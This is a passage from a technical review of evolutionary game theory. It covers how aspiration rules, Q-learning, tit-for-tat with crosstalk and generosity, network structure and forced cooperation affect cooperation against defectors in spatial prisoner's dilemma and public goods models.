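A fixed aspiration is a strong assumption, since people who earn more usually come to expect more. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in Spatial Prisoners Dilemma Game*, let each player's aspiration move 1 per cent of the way towards its latest payoff in every round, and otherwise kept the design. This small change reversed the result. For a starting aspiration A above 1 and up to 2, measured as a total over four neighbours, defectors take over the lattice if

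b < A

and cooperators survive if b is at least A. At A = 1.6 and b = 1.2, where Liu and colleagues found 70 per cent cooperators, Shi and colleagues found practically none. Above b = 1.6, where the fixed rule does badly, more than a fifth of the players still cooperated.

The collapse starts from a player with three defecting neighbours and one cooperating neighbour. As a cooperator it earns 1 and is dissatisfied. As a defector it earns b, and if b is below A it is still dissatisfied, so it keeps switching. This makes the payoffs of its three defecting neighbours swing between 4b and 3b, and their aspirations settle in between. Because 3b now falls short of their aspirations, they begin to switch too, and the swings reach the cooperators beyond. By then, most cooperators on the lattice have long earned 4 and expect nearly that much. One defecting neighbour brings them down to 3, and they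 start copying defectors. If b is at least A, the first player is satisfied as a defector and stops switching, so the collapse never starts, and a greater temptation here protects cooperation.

A small share of defectors can wipe out cooperation. At A = 1.6 and b = 1.2, cooperators could survive only if they made up more than 95 per cent of the lattice at the start, and were sure to survive only above 99 per cent. These thresholds fit the number of players with exactly three defecting neighbours, where the chain can begin. With defectors scattered over 5 per cent of the 10,000 sites, there are about five such players, and with 1 per cent the expected number is 0.04. For starting aspirations above 2 and up to 3, it takes larger clusters of defectors to start the chain, and above 3 a single defector is enough at any b above 1.

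Unlike permanent defectors, Shi and colleagues' defectors can switch strategies, and the chain runs through three players who do. A lone permanent defector would give its neighbours a steady payoff of 3, and their aspirations would slowly rise towards 3 without exceeding it. So for starting aspirations up to 3, a single planted defector should do less damage than a small cluster of players who keep switching. It is harder to say whether many planted defectors would also do less damage, because a player between several of them can still switch back and forth and unsettle others.

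### Switching without copying

In both lattice models, dissatisfied players copy a neighbour, so a strategy that has died out cannot return. Amaral, Wardil and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic win-stay-lose-shift strategy with dynamic aspirations in evolutionary social dilemmas*, kept the original "shift": a dissatisfied player changes to the opposite move, whether or not any neighbour uses it. The aspiration is the average payoff ū of the player's neighbours, and a player with payoff u switches with probability

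1 / (1 + exp[−(ū − u)/k]),

where k stands for noise, set at 0.1. This is the curve used for imitation, so a player who earns exactly its neighbours' average switches half the time.

Cooperation never disappeared in this model, whereas under imitation on the same lattice cooperators died out at a temptation of about 1.04. With switching, the share of cooperators declined smoothly as temptation rose and levelled off at about 20 per cent. An approximate calculation for very high temptation gives 20.9 per cent. The starting mixture made no difference.

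Defectors surrounded by defectors are dissatisfied. A single cooperator in a region of defectors earns nothing while its four neighbours each earn T from it, so it soon defects. But the defectors one step further out also earn nothing and see a neighbour earning T, so they switch to cooperation. Cooperation therefore skips the nearest neighbours and spreads to the next ones, filling the lattice with a loose chessboard pattern instead of compact blocks.

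Clustering therefore does not protect cooperators here, and the shape of the network matters little. On scale-free networks of 10,000 players, where imitation produces far more cooperation than on a lattice, Amaral and colleagues found that hubs barely increased cooperation, whether they used total payoffs or payoffs per link. The drawback of this robustness is that there are always some defectors, even in games where each player does best by cooperating. By the standards used for planted defectors, cooperation survives only in the weakest sense.

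Permanent defectors could not wipe out cooperation under this rule. A player surrounded by four of them earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects, and its neighbours never earn less than that, so it switches with probability at least one half at each opportunity. It therefore keeps cooperating now and then indefinitely, as an ordinary WSLS player does against a single defector.

### Players who learn from their own payoffs

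WSLS prescribes how to react to a payoff, but several groups have instead let players learn how to react. In Q-learning, a standard machine learning method, each player keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each move in each situation. After a round, it shifts the value of the move it made towards the payoff it received plus a discounted estimate of future payoffs. It then usually makes the move with the highest value, and occasionally a random one to keep exploring.

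Two such players can learn win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) without being given the rule. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that pairs of Q-learners sustain high cooperation by playing WSLS when they give weight to both past experience and future payoffs. When they forget quickly or look only at the next payoff, cooperation falls, and in part of that range both players always defect.

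On a lattice, the results depend on what players can observe. The simplest players in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) know only their own last move and payoff. Their cooperation was low but did not fall to zero as the temptation to defect rose. Mangold and colleagues explain that once everyone defects, nobody earns anything, so defection becomes less attractive. Setting P = S = 0 contributes to this, because a cooperator among defectors then earns no less than a defector. Removing players from the lattice raised the share of cooperators, but at low densities this mostly reflects isolated players choosing at random.

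Mangold and colleagues also gave players other options, such as copying the best neighbour or "persisting", which means keeping their current strategy and position. Cooperation lasted when some players persisted while others copied, even in conditions where it had been suppressed when players could only copy and move. A persisting defector resembles a planted one while it persists, but it chose to persist and can learn to stop.

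Three other lattice studies, in which every player learns, give players information about their neighbours. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) examines how much of this information players need, on both lattices and scale-free networks. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), players build a reputation by cooperating, and a learner whose neighbours have good reputations gives more weight to their average payoff when it judges its own success. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) also combines learning with reputation.

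In studies that mix learners with players who follow a fixed rule, the fixed players have been cooperative. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (2025) makes a random share of the players on a lattice "hard" conditional cooperators, who never learn, and *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024) does the same with tit-for-tat players. No one appears to have tested permanent defectors among Q-learners on a lattice.

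In the donation game, a learner surrounded by permanent defectors loses by cooperating and gets nothing by defecting. It would learn to defect and then cooperate only when exploring. At the 1 per cent exploration rate in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, that is about one round in 200, compared with every other round under WSLS. A learner with one permanent defector and three learning neighbours is harder to predict, because the neighbours' behaviour changes while it learns. With payoffs of P = S = 0, even a learner surrounded by defectors would have no reason to prefer either move, so a test that used them would understate how well learners protect themselves.

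## Tit-for-tat applied to each neighbour separately

A tit-for-tat (TFT) player helps a permanent defector once and refuses from then on. Win-stay, lose-shift would have the player help every other round, and the accumulated-payoff rule would have it help at some rate forever if its other neighbours helped it enough. But TFT needs more memory than either rule, because the player must keep a separate record of each neighbour. If these records get mixed up, a single defector can end all cooperation on a network.

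TFT won both of Axelrod's tournaments. According to the textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity*, a later study of 45,600 tournaments found that Axelrod's lessons about successful strategies do not hold in general, because success depends heavily on the opponents and the payoffs.

### What a defector can earn

Suppose two players play the donation game repeatedly, and after each round they play another with probability w, so the game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Their expected total payoffs are as follows.

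| Row player's total payoff | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | (b − c)/(1 − w) | −c |
| **Always defect** | b | 0 |

If nearly everyone plays TFT, a lone defector earns b while the others earn (b − c)/(1 − w). TFT therefore resists defectors who can spread if

b/c > 1/w

At w = 0.9, a b/c of 1.11 is enough, against 2.11 under win-stay, lose-shift.

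A population of defectors is stable too, because a lone TFT player among them loses c and they lose nothing. TFT needs a minimum share of the population before it can grow. In a large mixed population where a share x plays TFT, its payoff is higher than that of defection if

x > c(1 − w) / (w(b − c))

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, two TFT players earn 20 each from their game, a defector earns 3 from a TFT player, and a TFT player loses 1 to a defector. If x is the share of TFT players, they earn 20x − (1 − x) on average and defectors earn 3x, so TFT grows once x is above 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent. At w = 0.5, where a game lasts two rounds on average, x must exceed 50 per cent.

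### One defector on a ring

The effect of planted defectors depends on whether the tit-for-tat players next to them keep cooperating with everybody else. That in turn depends on whether a player can choose a separate action for each neighbour.

We can reuse the ring of five from the win-stay, lose-shift example, in which player 1 always defects. We set b = 3 and c = 1, and every linked pair plays in every round. In the first version, players 2 to 5 play TFT against each neighbour separately. In the second, each of them must make the same move against both neighbours, and defects if either neighbour defected in the previous round. The table gives each player's payoff per round.

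| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate answers** | | | |
| Player 1, the defector | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Players 2 and 5, beside the defector | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Players 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **One move for all neighbours** | | | |
| Player 1, the defector | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Players 2 and 5, beside the defector | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Players 3 and 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

When players can choose a separate move for each neighbour, players 2 and 5 each lose 1 to the defector in the first round and then refuse to cooperate with it, but they keep cooperating with players 3 and 4. When players must make the same move towards all their neighbours, players 2 and 5 also defect against players 3 and 4 in round 2, even though those two have cooperated and never meet the defector. Players 3 and 4 then defect in round 3, and nobody cooperates again.

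The same cascade runs through any connected network. Players one step from the defector start defecting after one round, those two steps away after two, and so on. The number of rounds until everyone defects is at most the number of links on the shortest path between the two players who are furthest apart, which is 50 on a ring of 100 players and one on a complete graph. Unlike the defection that win-stay, lose-shift players pass on, this defection never clears up, because each player always has a neighbour closer to the source who is still defecting.

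A more tolerant trigger can stop the cascade. If players 2 and 5 defected only when more than half of their neighbours did, they would keep cooperating, but they would then help player 1 in every round.

No value of b/c can stop the cascade, because players react to moves, not payoffs. Under the accumulated-payoff rule on the same ring, a b/c of 2 is enough for players 2 to 5 to grant every request, including the defector's, so player 1 collects b in every round. When b/c is below 1.24, all help on the ring dies out. TFT that answers each neighbour separately gives the defector almost nothing and sustains cooperation at any b/c above 1.

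The difference is largest where there are many defectors. Under the accumulated-payoff rule on a square lattice, two neighbouring conditional players surrounded by defectors keep helping each other only if b/c exceeds 4. Two TFT players in that position each lose c to each of their three defecting neighbours in the first round, then cooperate with each other for the rest of the game. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, each earns an expected 20 − 3 = 17.

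When players apply tit-for-tat to each neighbour separately, the shape of the network affects cooperation only by determining how many links include a defector. If a share f of the players, chosen at random, always defect, about (1 − f)² of the links join two conditional players on any network. Cooperation therefore lasts on about half of all links when 30 per cent of the players defect. Defectors on the hubs of a scale-free graph prevent cooperation on many more links than the same number placed at random, and a single defector at the centre of a star prevents it on every link.

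### Mixing up neighbours

Real players probably fall somewhere between responding to each neighbour separately and making the same move towards everyone. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) models this range. At each step, two linked players chosen at random play one round. Each player keeps a separate memory for every neighbour, but with probability γ it acts on its memory of the last player it met instead. The player might confuse its neighbours, or it might deliberately pass on the treatment it has just received, as in generalized reciprocity.

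If the conditional players use TFT, any γ above zero lets a single permanent defector eventually turn all of them into defectors on any connected network, and a small γ only delays this. Every TFT move after the first copies an earlier one. Without crosstalk, copies pass only between the same two players, so copies of the defector's moves stay on its own links. With crosstalk, copies can spread through the network. Only the permanent defector keeps making moves that aren't copies, so eventually every move in circulation is a copy of one of its defections.

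Generous tit-for-tat avoids the collapse. Its players always answer cooperation with cooperation and forgive a defection with probability q. Each act of forgiveness is a new cooperative move, so the network has a source of cooperation as well as of defection. Reiter and colleagues put one defector at the centre of a five-by-five lattice, with q = 1/3 and γ = 0.5, and found that only the players near the defector earned noticeably less.

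For the ring of five with the same q and γ, their equations give a cooperation rate of 62 per cent for the two players beside the defector and 90 per cent for the other two. Under win-stay, lose-shift, where each player makes one move for both neighbours, the rates were 55 and 67 per cent.

Generosity also benefits defectors. Reiter and colleagues calculated how much crosstalk a population of 16 could tolerate before a lone defector earned more than the generous players' average, again with b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/3. The limit was γ = 0.85 on a ring and 0.41 on a complete graph. On a ring, each player has only two neighbours and has often just met the one it now faces. In that case, acting on its last memory changes nothing.

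At the limit on the complete graph, the generous players still cooperate in about 92 per cent of their moves, so defection has hardly spread. The defector gains because players who mix up their neighbours treat it almost like anybody else. It receives help in well over half of its meetings, instead of the third that q alone would give it.

The best level of generosity therefore first rises and then falls as crosstalk increases. A little forgiveness stops defection from spreading when crosstalk is rare, but when crosstalk is common, some defection will spread anyway and it matters more to keep the defector's payoff low.

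Reiter and colleagues also let players imitate others from the whole population instead of only their neighbours, which ruled out any benefit from cooperators forming clusters. With b/c = 10 and γ = 0.5, generous strategies evolved on a ring and on a square lattice but not on a complete graph.

### How generous a player can afford to be

Even without crosstalk, occasional mistakes give players a reason to forgive, because two TFT players do not recover from one on their own. Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017), in *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, calculate that in an endless game with any positive error rate, the two players average (b − c)/2 per round, half of what they would earn without errors. The average is this low because the four possible outcomes of a round become equally common over time.

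Mistakes alone do not let defectors take over. Baek and colleagues found that when unconditional cooperators are also present and there is some mutation, a large well-mixed population usually settles with a share c/b playing TFT and the rest split almost equally between unconditional cooperators and defectors. At b/c = 3, each of the three strategies has about a third of the population.

A population of generous players resists defectors who can spread if

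q < 1 − c/(wb)

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, players can forgive up to 63 per cent of defections. If they never forgive (q = 0), the condition becomes b/c > 1/w, the same as for tit-for-tat (TFT).

This calculation assumes that anyone who considers copying another player knows that player's average payoff over all rounds and all partners. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, examined what happens if people compare only the payoffs from their very last round. In a generous population, a resident's last payoff is almost always b − c. A lone defector's last payoff is b if its partner happened to cooperate in that round and 0 if not. The first case has a probability of 1 − w + wq and makes defection look attractive, even if the defector earned nothing in all the other rounds. When players strongly prefer whatever earned more, generous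 tit-for-tat is safe only if this case occurs less than half the time, or

q < 1 − 1/(2w)

At w = 0.9, the limit falls from 63 to 44 per cent. The limit no longer depends on b/c, because only the order of the payoffs matters and b is larger than b − c whatever the ratio. Even strict TFT now needs w above one half.

Glynatsi and colleagues simulated a well-mixed population, not a network, in which players could adopt any strategy that responds to the partner's last move. When players remembered only their last payoff, rather than having perfect memory, the average cooperation rate fell from 52 to 37 per cent at b/c = 3 and from 98 to 51 per cent at b/c = 10. Remembering the last two or three payoffs brought the rates close to those with perfect memory.

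### Spreading defectors on a regular graph

Networks help TFT resist the spread of defectors, though how much depends on how strategies spread. In *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007) worked out the conditions for large regular graphs where every player has k ≥ 3 neighbours. They assumed weak selection, as in the degree rule, and players who answer each neighbour separately. The four update rules they considered fall into two pairs, with similar results within each pair.

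- **Competition for an empty site**, the kind of updating behind the degree rule. Imitation in proportion to fitness gives similar results.
- **Competition between direct neighbours**, in which offspring replace a random neighbour. The conditions are the same if players compare payoffs with one random neighbour.

In both cases, the effect of the network is the same as adding a correction to the payoffs of a mixed population. When neighbours compete for an empty site, the correction for TFT against always defect is, in the form that *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* gives it,

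[(k + 1)A + B − C − (k + 1)D] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]

where A is the payoff of TFT against itself, B of TFT against a defector, C of a defector against TFT and D of a defector against another defector. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, these are 20, −1, 3 and 0. On a graph with four neighbours per player, the correction is (100 − 1 − 3)/10 = 9.6. A TFT player's payoff against a defector effectively rises from −1 to 8.6, and a defector's payoff against TFT falls from 3 to −6.6. TFT then has the advantage at any share of the population, so the minimum share of 5.6 per cent disappears.

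The table shows the b/c that TFT needs at w = 0.5, a much shorter game.

| | Mixed population | Competition for an empty site, k = 3 | Same, k = 10 | Competition between neighbours, k = 3 | Same, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Established TFT resists defectors** | 2 | 1.55 | 1.83 | 2.5 | 2.11 |
| **Selection favours a single TFT player among defectors** | 4 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 3.25 | 3.73 |
| **TFT has the advantage at any share** | Never | 1.86 | 5.29 | 4 | 11 |

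When neighbours compete for an empty site, every threshold is lower than in a mixed population, and having fewer neighbours always helps TFT. When direct neighbours compete, established TFT players resist defectors less easily than in a mixed population, but a single TFT player gets started more easily. Ohtsuki and Nowak attribute the difference to distance. Two neighbours of an empty site usually do not play against each other, so a defector competing for the site has not necessarily just exploited its rival.

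For competition over an empty site, established TFT resists defectors if

b/c > (k² − w) / (k + w(k² − k − 1))

At w = 0 the right-hand side is k, which gives the degree rule for plain cooperators. As w approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches 1 for any k. The number of neighbours therefore matters most when games are short, and repetition can substitute for a sparse network.

Repetition matters even more when neighbours compete directly, since plain cooperators never have the advantage then. Repetition also lets conditional players succeed on a ring where players compare payoffs with one neighbour, a setting in which the accumulated-payoff rule failed at any b/c. A TFT player at the end of a row of TFT players earns (b − c)/(1 − w) from the player behind it and loses c to the defector beside it, whose total is b. The TFT player earns more than the defector if b/c is above 2/w − 1, which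 is 1.22 at w = 0.9.

Ohtsuki and Nowak also considered players who make more mistakes the more neighbours they have. Suppose the game is endless, neighbours compete for an empty site, and a player with ten neighbours chooses the wrong move a quarter of the time. Selection then favours a single TFT player at a b/c above 1.29 if everyone has three neighbours, 2.79 with ten and 23.5 with a hundred. The assumed error rates are very high, but it is plausible that mistakes increase with the number of neighbours. If they do, TFT needs a sparse network even when the game never ends.

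### Invasion by way of unconditional cooperators

These results compare TFT with one rival strategy. With more strategies available, unconditional cooperators can spread among TFT players, since both earn the same when no one defects. Defectors can then exploit the unconditional cooperators. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, a rare defector earns 3 from a TFT player and 30 from an unconditional cooperator, while everyone else earns 20. Defectors do better than the others once unconditional cooperators make up more than 63 per cent of the population. This threshold equals the limit on q, because a defector's average earnings are the same whether all players forgive 63 per cent of defections or 63 per cent of players forgive every defection.

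van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, call such a sequence an indirect invasion. They allowed every strategy that a finite automaton can carry out, which is an infinite set, and found that each one has neutral mutants that open the door to others. Repetition alone produced endless swings between cooperation and defection, with defection clearly the more common. With repetition and a small amount of assortment, meaning that players meet others of their own type somewhat more often than by chance, selection favoured high levels of cooperation through conditional strategies. A network on which strategies spread locally creates this kind of assortment.

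The pessimistic half of that result may depend on population size and mutation rate. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated mixed populations whose members could base their strategies on the previous one or two rounds. With 1,000 players, strong selection and between 0.5 and 5 per cent of players mutating per generation, the population cooperated nearly all the time, even when the cost was 95 per cent of the benefit. Small populations did much worse. In both large and small populations, cooperation usually ended when reciprocators became too lenient, but in large ones mutation maintained a diverse mixture of strategies that slowed this drift. Mutation also shortened the periods of defection by supplying TFT-like players who could invade together.

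### One number for the network and one for the rules

Ohtsuki and Nowak's formulas cover regular graphs and two strategies. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, found a formula for any network and for whole families of strategies. The formula still assumes weak selection, imitation between neighbours, and new strategies that appear so rarely that one usually takes over or dies out before the next arrives. In the paper, cooperation "emerges" if more than half of all moves are cooperative in the long run.

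The network enters through a single number, the network coefficient τ, which is the b/c that plain cooperation needs in a game played once. On a large regular graph with four neighbours per player, τ is about 4. If the game repeats endlessly without errors, the threshold for reactive rules, which respond only to the partner's last move, falls from τ to

(5τ + 1) / (τ + 5)

For memory-one rules, which also take account of the player's own last move and so include win-stay, lose-shift, it falls to

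(529τ + 239) / (239τ + 529)

At τ = 4, the thresholds are 21/9, or about 2.3, and 2,355/1,485, or about 1.6. They are higher than Ohtsuki and Nowak's, which approach 1 in very long games, because here TFT has to compete with every other rule in its family, including ones that undermine it.

Both formulas level off as τ grows, at 5 for reactive rules and about 2.2 for memory-one rules. A network that would need a b/c of 100 for plain cooperation needs less than 5 when players reciprocate, so the shape of the network matters much less in a repeated game.

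Repetition also helps on networks so dense that τ is negative, where no b/c is high enough for plain cooperation. A complete graph of N players has τ = −(N − 1). With 50 players, the formulas give b/c thresholds of about 5.5 for reactive rules and 2.3 for memory-one rules. Reactive cooperation remains impossible only on networks with τ between −5 and −1, and memory-one cooperation only on those with τ between −2.2 and −1.

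For reactive rules that respond with certainty, any error removes the advantage of repetition, and the threshold at τ = 4 rises from 2.3 back to 4. These rules are unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, TFT and the reverse of TFT, which does the opposite of the partner's last move. Even when errors are rare, two TFT players cooperate half the time in the long run, and so do two players of the reverse rule. TFT gives b to unconditional cooperators and almost nothing to defectors, while the reverse rule does the opposite, so these effects cancel and repetition no longer favours either side.

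This is a weakness of that family of rules more than of reciprocity. Memory-one rules that respond with certainty keep an advantage as long as errors are rare. Reactive rules that respond with some probability, such as generous tit-for-tat, also keep an advantage, but it shrinks steadily as errors become more common. Sun and colleagues found that longer memories helped further when the game was likely to continue.

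### Players who look ahead instead of copying

In all these models, defection spreads because players imitate success. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2018), in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties*, object that copying a successful neighbour makes little sense on an irregular network, since the neighbour's success may come from its position. Their players instead estimate what they would earn by cooperating or by defecting, without seeing anyone else's payoff, and choose the better option.

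Conditional cooperators in this model respond to a defecting neighbour by refusing to play with it for a while, and then they try again. Let P be the probability that such a player is exploited in a given round by a neighbour who never stops defecting. Suppose a player has k neighbours, of whom m are conditional cooperators. In the long run, cooperating earns m(b − c) per round from these m and loses (k − m)Pc to the others. Defecting earns mPb, from cooperators who are trying again. Cooperating is better if

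b/c > 1 + (k/m) × P/(1 − P)

P is roughly the square root of the rate at which players revise their strategy. If each player revises once every 100 rounds on average, P is 0.096. A player with four neighbours then needs a b/c of 1.11 if all four are conditional cooperators, 1.21 if two are and 1.42 if only one is.

The ratio k/m is the same as d/q in the accumulated-payoff rule, but here it multiplies a small number. On a regular graph, a player with half its neighbours defecting needs a b/c of 2 to keep helping under the accumulated-payoff rule and 1.21 under this one. The formula assumes neighbours who defect forever, so it also holds for planted defectors.

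Players must look more than one round ahead to cooperate, because defecting earns more in any single round. Dercole and colleagues simulated 1,000 players, of whom only 1 per cent began as conditional cooperators. Once b/c was high enough, cooperation took over every type of network they tested, though the complete network was the least favourable to it.

A hub can help or hinder the spread of cooperation, depending on whether it starts as a cooperator or a defector. On a star with 100 outer players, a defecting hub with one cooperating neighbour needs a b/c of about 11.6 before it will switch to cooperation, at the same revision rate. If the hub starts as the only cooperator, each outer player's only neighbour cooperates, so a b/c of 1.11 is enough for that player to switch. The hub loses by cooperating at first, but it continues until it next revises its strategy. At a b/c of 1.21, at least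 half of the outer players must have switched by then for the hub to keep cooperating, and Dercole and colleagues calculate that the chance of this is slightly above one half.

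## Conditional and unconditional strategies competing on a lattice

Unconditional cooperators can make tit-for-tat (TFT) vulnerable to invasion by defectors on a lattice, as they can in mixed populations. Where players copy more successful neighbours, this can happen in one region while TFT persists in the next.

On a square lattice with only TFT players and unconditional cooperators, and payoffs T = b, R = 1 and P = S = 0, everyone cooperates with four neighbours and earns 4 per round. If one player starts to defect when b = 1.6, its TFT neighbours soon stop cooperating with it, but each unconditional cooperator beside it still gives it 1.6 per round. With two such neighbours it earns 3.2, while its neighbours earn 3 each from their other partners and so start to copy it. If 10 per cent of the players are unconditional cooperators, scattered at random, a new defector has a 5 per cent chance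 of having at least two beside it. If half are, the chance is 69 per cent.

Unconditional cooperators can become that common by chance. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, simulated a mixed population of 20 that spent much of its time drifting between TFT and unconditional cooperation. Mistakes speed this up, because unconditional cooperators do not retaliate against accidental defections. TFT can return after defectors have taken over. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, a single TFT player takes over a population of 100 defectors with a probability of 1.3 per cent, slightly higher than by chance alone.

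Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found that a finite mixed population could cycle between cooperation and defection yet spend almost all of its time at the tit-for-tat (TFT) stage.

### Forcing some players to cooperate

Szabó, Antal and colleagues (2000), in *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints*, put all three strategies on a lattice with the payoffs above. A random player copies a random neighbour's strategy only if the neighbour earned more. When the lattice started with just unconditional cooperators and defectors, the defectors always won. When it also started with some TFT players, the defectors died out on any large lattice.

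A four-by-four block of TFT players is enough to ensure this. Even if defectors take over its outer ring, each of the four players in the middle still has two TFT neighbours and earns 2. A defector beside them has at most one unconditional cooperator to exploit, so it earns at most b, which is below 2. In the runs without noise in *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, defectors also spread briefly before TFT predominated.

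Once the defectors are gone, everyone gets a payoff of 4. Nobody has a neighbour with a higher payoff to copy, so the mixture of TFT and unconditional cooperation freezes. Szabó and colleagues then added an outside force, such as a government that obliges some people to cooperate. Whenever a player was due to update, it became an unconditional cooperator with probability p and otherwise followed the usual rule.

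| Probability p of forced cooperation | Strategies that survive on a square lattice, b between 1.5 and 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | TFT and unconditional cooperation |
| Above 0, up to 0.133 | All three |
| 0.133 to 0.368 | Unconditional cooperation and defection |
| Above 0.368 | Unconditional cooperation |

A little forced cooperation thus brings the defectors back. Unconditional cooperators accumulate inside TFT territory until a nearby group of defectors can invade it. TFT players then replace the defectors, and unconditional cooperators begin to accumulate again. This is cyclic dominance, as in rock-paper-scissors. The time between invasions at any one site is proportional to 1/p.

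Whether TFT survives this pressure depends on the shape of the network. On a cubic lattice, TFT lasted up to a p of about 0.15, slightly higher than on the square lattice. On a ring, it died out at every p that Szabó and colleagues simulated. Their equations show that TFT also dies out in a mixed population for any p above 0, and that defectors make up 89 per cent of the population at p = 0.1.

*On the Role of External Constraints*, a follow-up by the same group, compared forced cooperation with random mutation, in which a player switches to either of the other two strategies. At low rates, the players earned more under random mutation, even though it creates defectors. Those defectors exploit small patches of unconditional cooperators before the patches can grow, and TFT players then remove the defectors. A few scattered defectors therefore protect TFT from the slow spread of unconditional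 cooperation. Planted defectors might have a similar effect, but neither study included any.

### When tit-for-tat has to pay for its information

Unlike unconditional cooperators and defectors, TFT players have to watch their neighbours. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs*, charged them an inspection cost m for each neighbour. The table gives the row player's payoff per neighbour. It leaves out the first round, when TFT cooperates with a defector, on the assumption that players change strategy much more rarely than they play.

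| | Unconditional cooperator | Defector | TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Defector** | b | 0 | 0 |
| **TFT** | 1 − m | −m | 1 − m |

The inspection cost m replaces the outside force in the earlier model. A TFT player surrounded by cooperating neighbours earns 4 − 4m, while an unconditional cooperator beside it earns 4. At m = 0.1 and the simulations' noise level (K = 0.1), a TFT player that compares itself with the unconditional cooperator copies it 98 per cent of the time.

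Inspection also weakens TFT against defectors, who earn nothing from TFT players. Two TFT players alone among defectors earn 1 − 4m each, so they do better than the defectors only if m is below 0.25. In a two-by-two block each earns 2 − 4m, which raises the limit on m to 0.5. On a straight front, where a TFT player has three TFT neighbours, the limit is 0.75.

Szolnoki and colleagues summarised the simulations in a phase diagram. One axis is the temptation b, from 1 to 2, and the other is the inspection cost. On the square lattice the diagram has three regions, each showing which strategies survive in the long run.

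| Temptation | Inspection cost | Long-run state |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | Above a very low limit | Unconditional cooperators and defectors coexist |
| Any | Below a limit that rises with temptation | All three coexist |
| Too high for unconditional cooperators alone | Above that limit | Only defectors |

In the first region, unconditional cooperators survive through network reciprocity, and the cost of TFT is unnecessary. At higher temptations, they survive only where TFT does. At b = 1.99, nearly the highest temptation in the diagram, all three strategies coexist if m is below 0.468. This threshold is close to 0.5, the most that a two-by-two block can sustain.

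The limit on the inspection cost is lower at milder temptations, so cooperation does not survive across the whole range at a cost of 0.46. The critical point is the temptation at which clusters of unconditional cooperators first fail without tit-for-tat (TFT) players. In a variant on a random regular graph, where an exploited cooperator loses 0.05 instead of earning nothing, the three regions meet at a temptation of b = 1.067 and an inspection cost of m = 0.269. If the limit rises from there as it does on the square lattice, cooperation can survive at any temptation as long as inspection costs no more than about a quarter of the reward for mutual cooperation.

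A greater temptation to defect, b, helps TFT because defectors spread faster into areas of unconditional cooperators, which gives TFT players more defectors to replace. In a cycle of three strategies, a direct advantage to one strategy mostly benefits the strategy that replaces it.

### Why random links make the cycle dangerous

On a square lattice, defectors advance in some places while TFT players advance in others, so the overall shares stay roughly constant. Szolnoki and colleagues then used a random regular graph on which every player also had four neighbours. When the temptation to defect was high, the whole population went through the cycle together. At the highest temptations, almost everyone was an unconditional cooperator, then a defector, then a TFT player, and then an unconditional cooperator again.

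This happens because random links let an invasion jump to distant parts of the network. Szabó and Fáth describe the same change in a related game, in which players can decline to play instead of using TFT. In that game, moving about 10 per cent of a lattice's links to random places was enough to synchronise the cycles.

Small changes in the inspection cost m can start or stop the oscillations. At b = 1.6, in a population of 25 million, the strategies' shares oscillated at m = 0.01, settled at 0.08, oscillated increasingly strongly as m rose from 0.125 to 0.17, and settled again at 0.25. At higher costs, only defectors remained.

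Large oscillations can wipe out a strategy when it becomes rare. This happened even in populations of 25 million, so Szolnoki and colleagues let one player in 100,000 change strategy at random in each step. Without such mutations, the outcome depends on which strategy disappears first. If TFT disappears when the temptation to defect is high, defectors eliminate the remaining cooperators. If defectors disappear, unconditional cooperators replace TFT players because they avoid the inspection cost, which leaves the population defenceless against any later defector. The square lattice thus protects cooperation better than a random graph with the same number of links per player.

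The lattice models above use only TFT, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, and this choice of strategies may also favor cooperation. García and Traulsen point out that two of the three are cooperative. In their mixed populations, cooperation was modestly lower when players could use any strategy based on the partner's last move, including one that cooperates once and then always defects.

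### Cautious cooperators in group projects

TFT responds to one neighbour at a time. In a public goods game, a player's contribution benefits everyone in the group, so a conditional cooperator can withhold it only from the whole group, not from a single defector.

Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, simulated conditional and unconditional strategies competing on a square lattice. Each player and its four neighbours form a group, so each player belongs to five groups, its own and those of its neighbours. A contribution costs 1. The game multiplies each group's total by r and divides the result equally among the five members. A contributor gets back only r/5 of its own contribution, so contributing to a group of defectors loses money whenever r is below 5.

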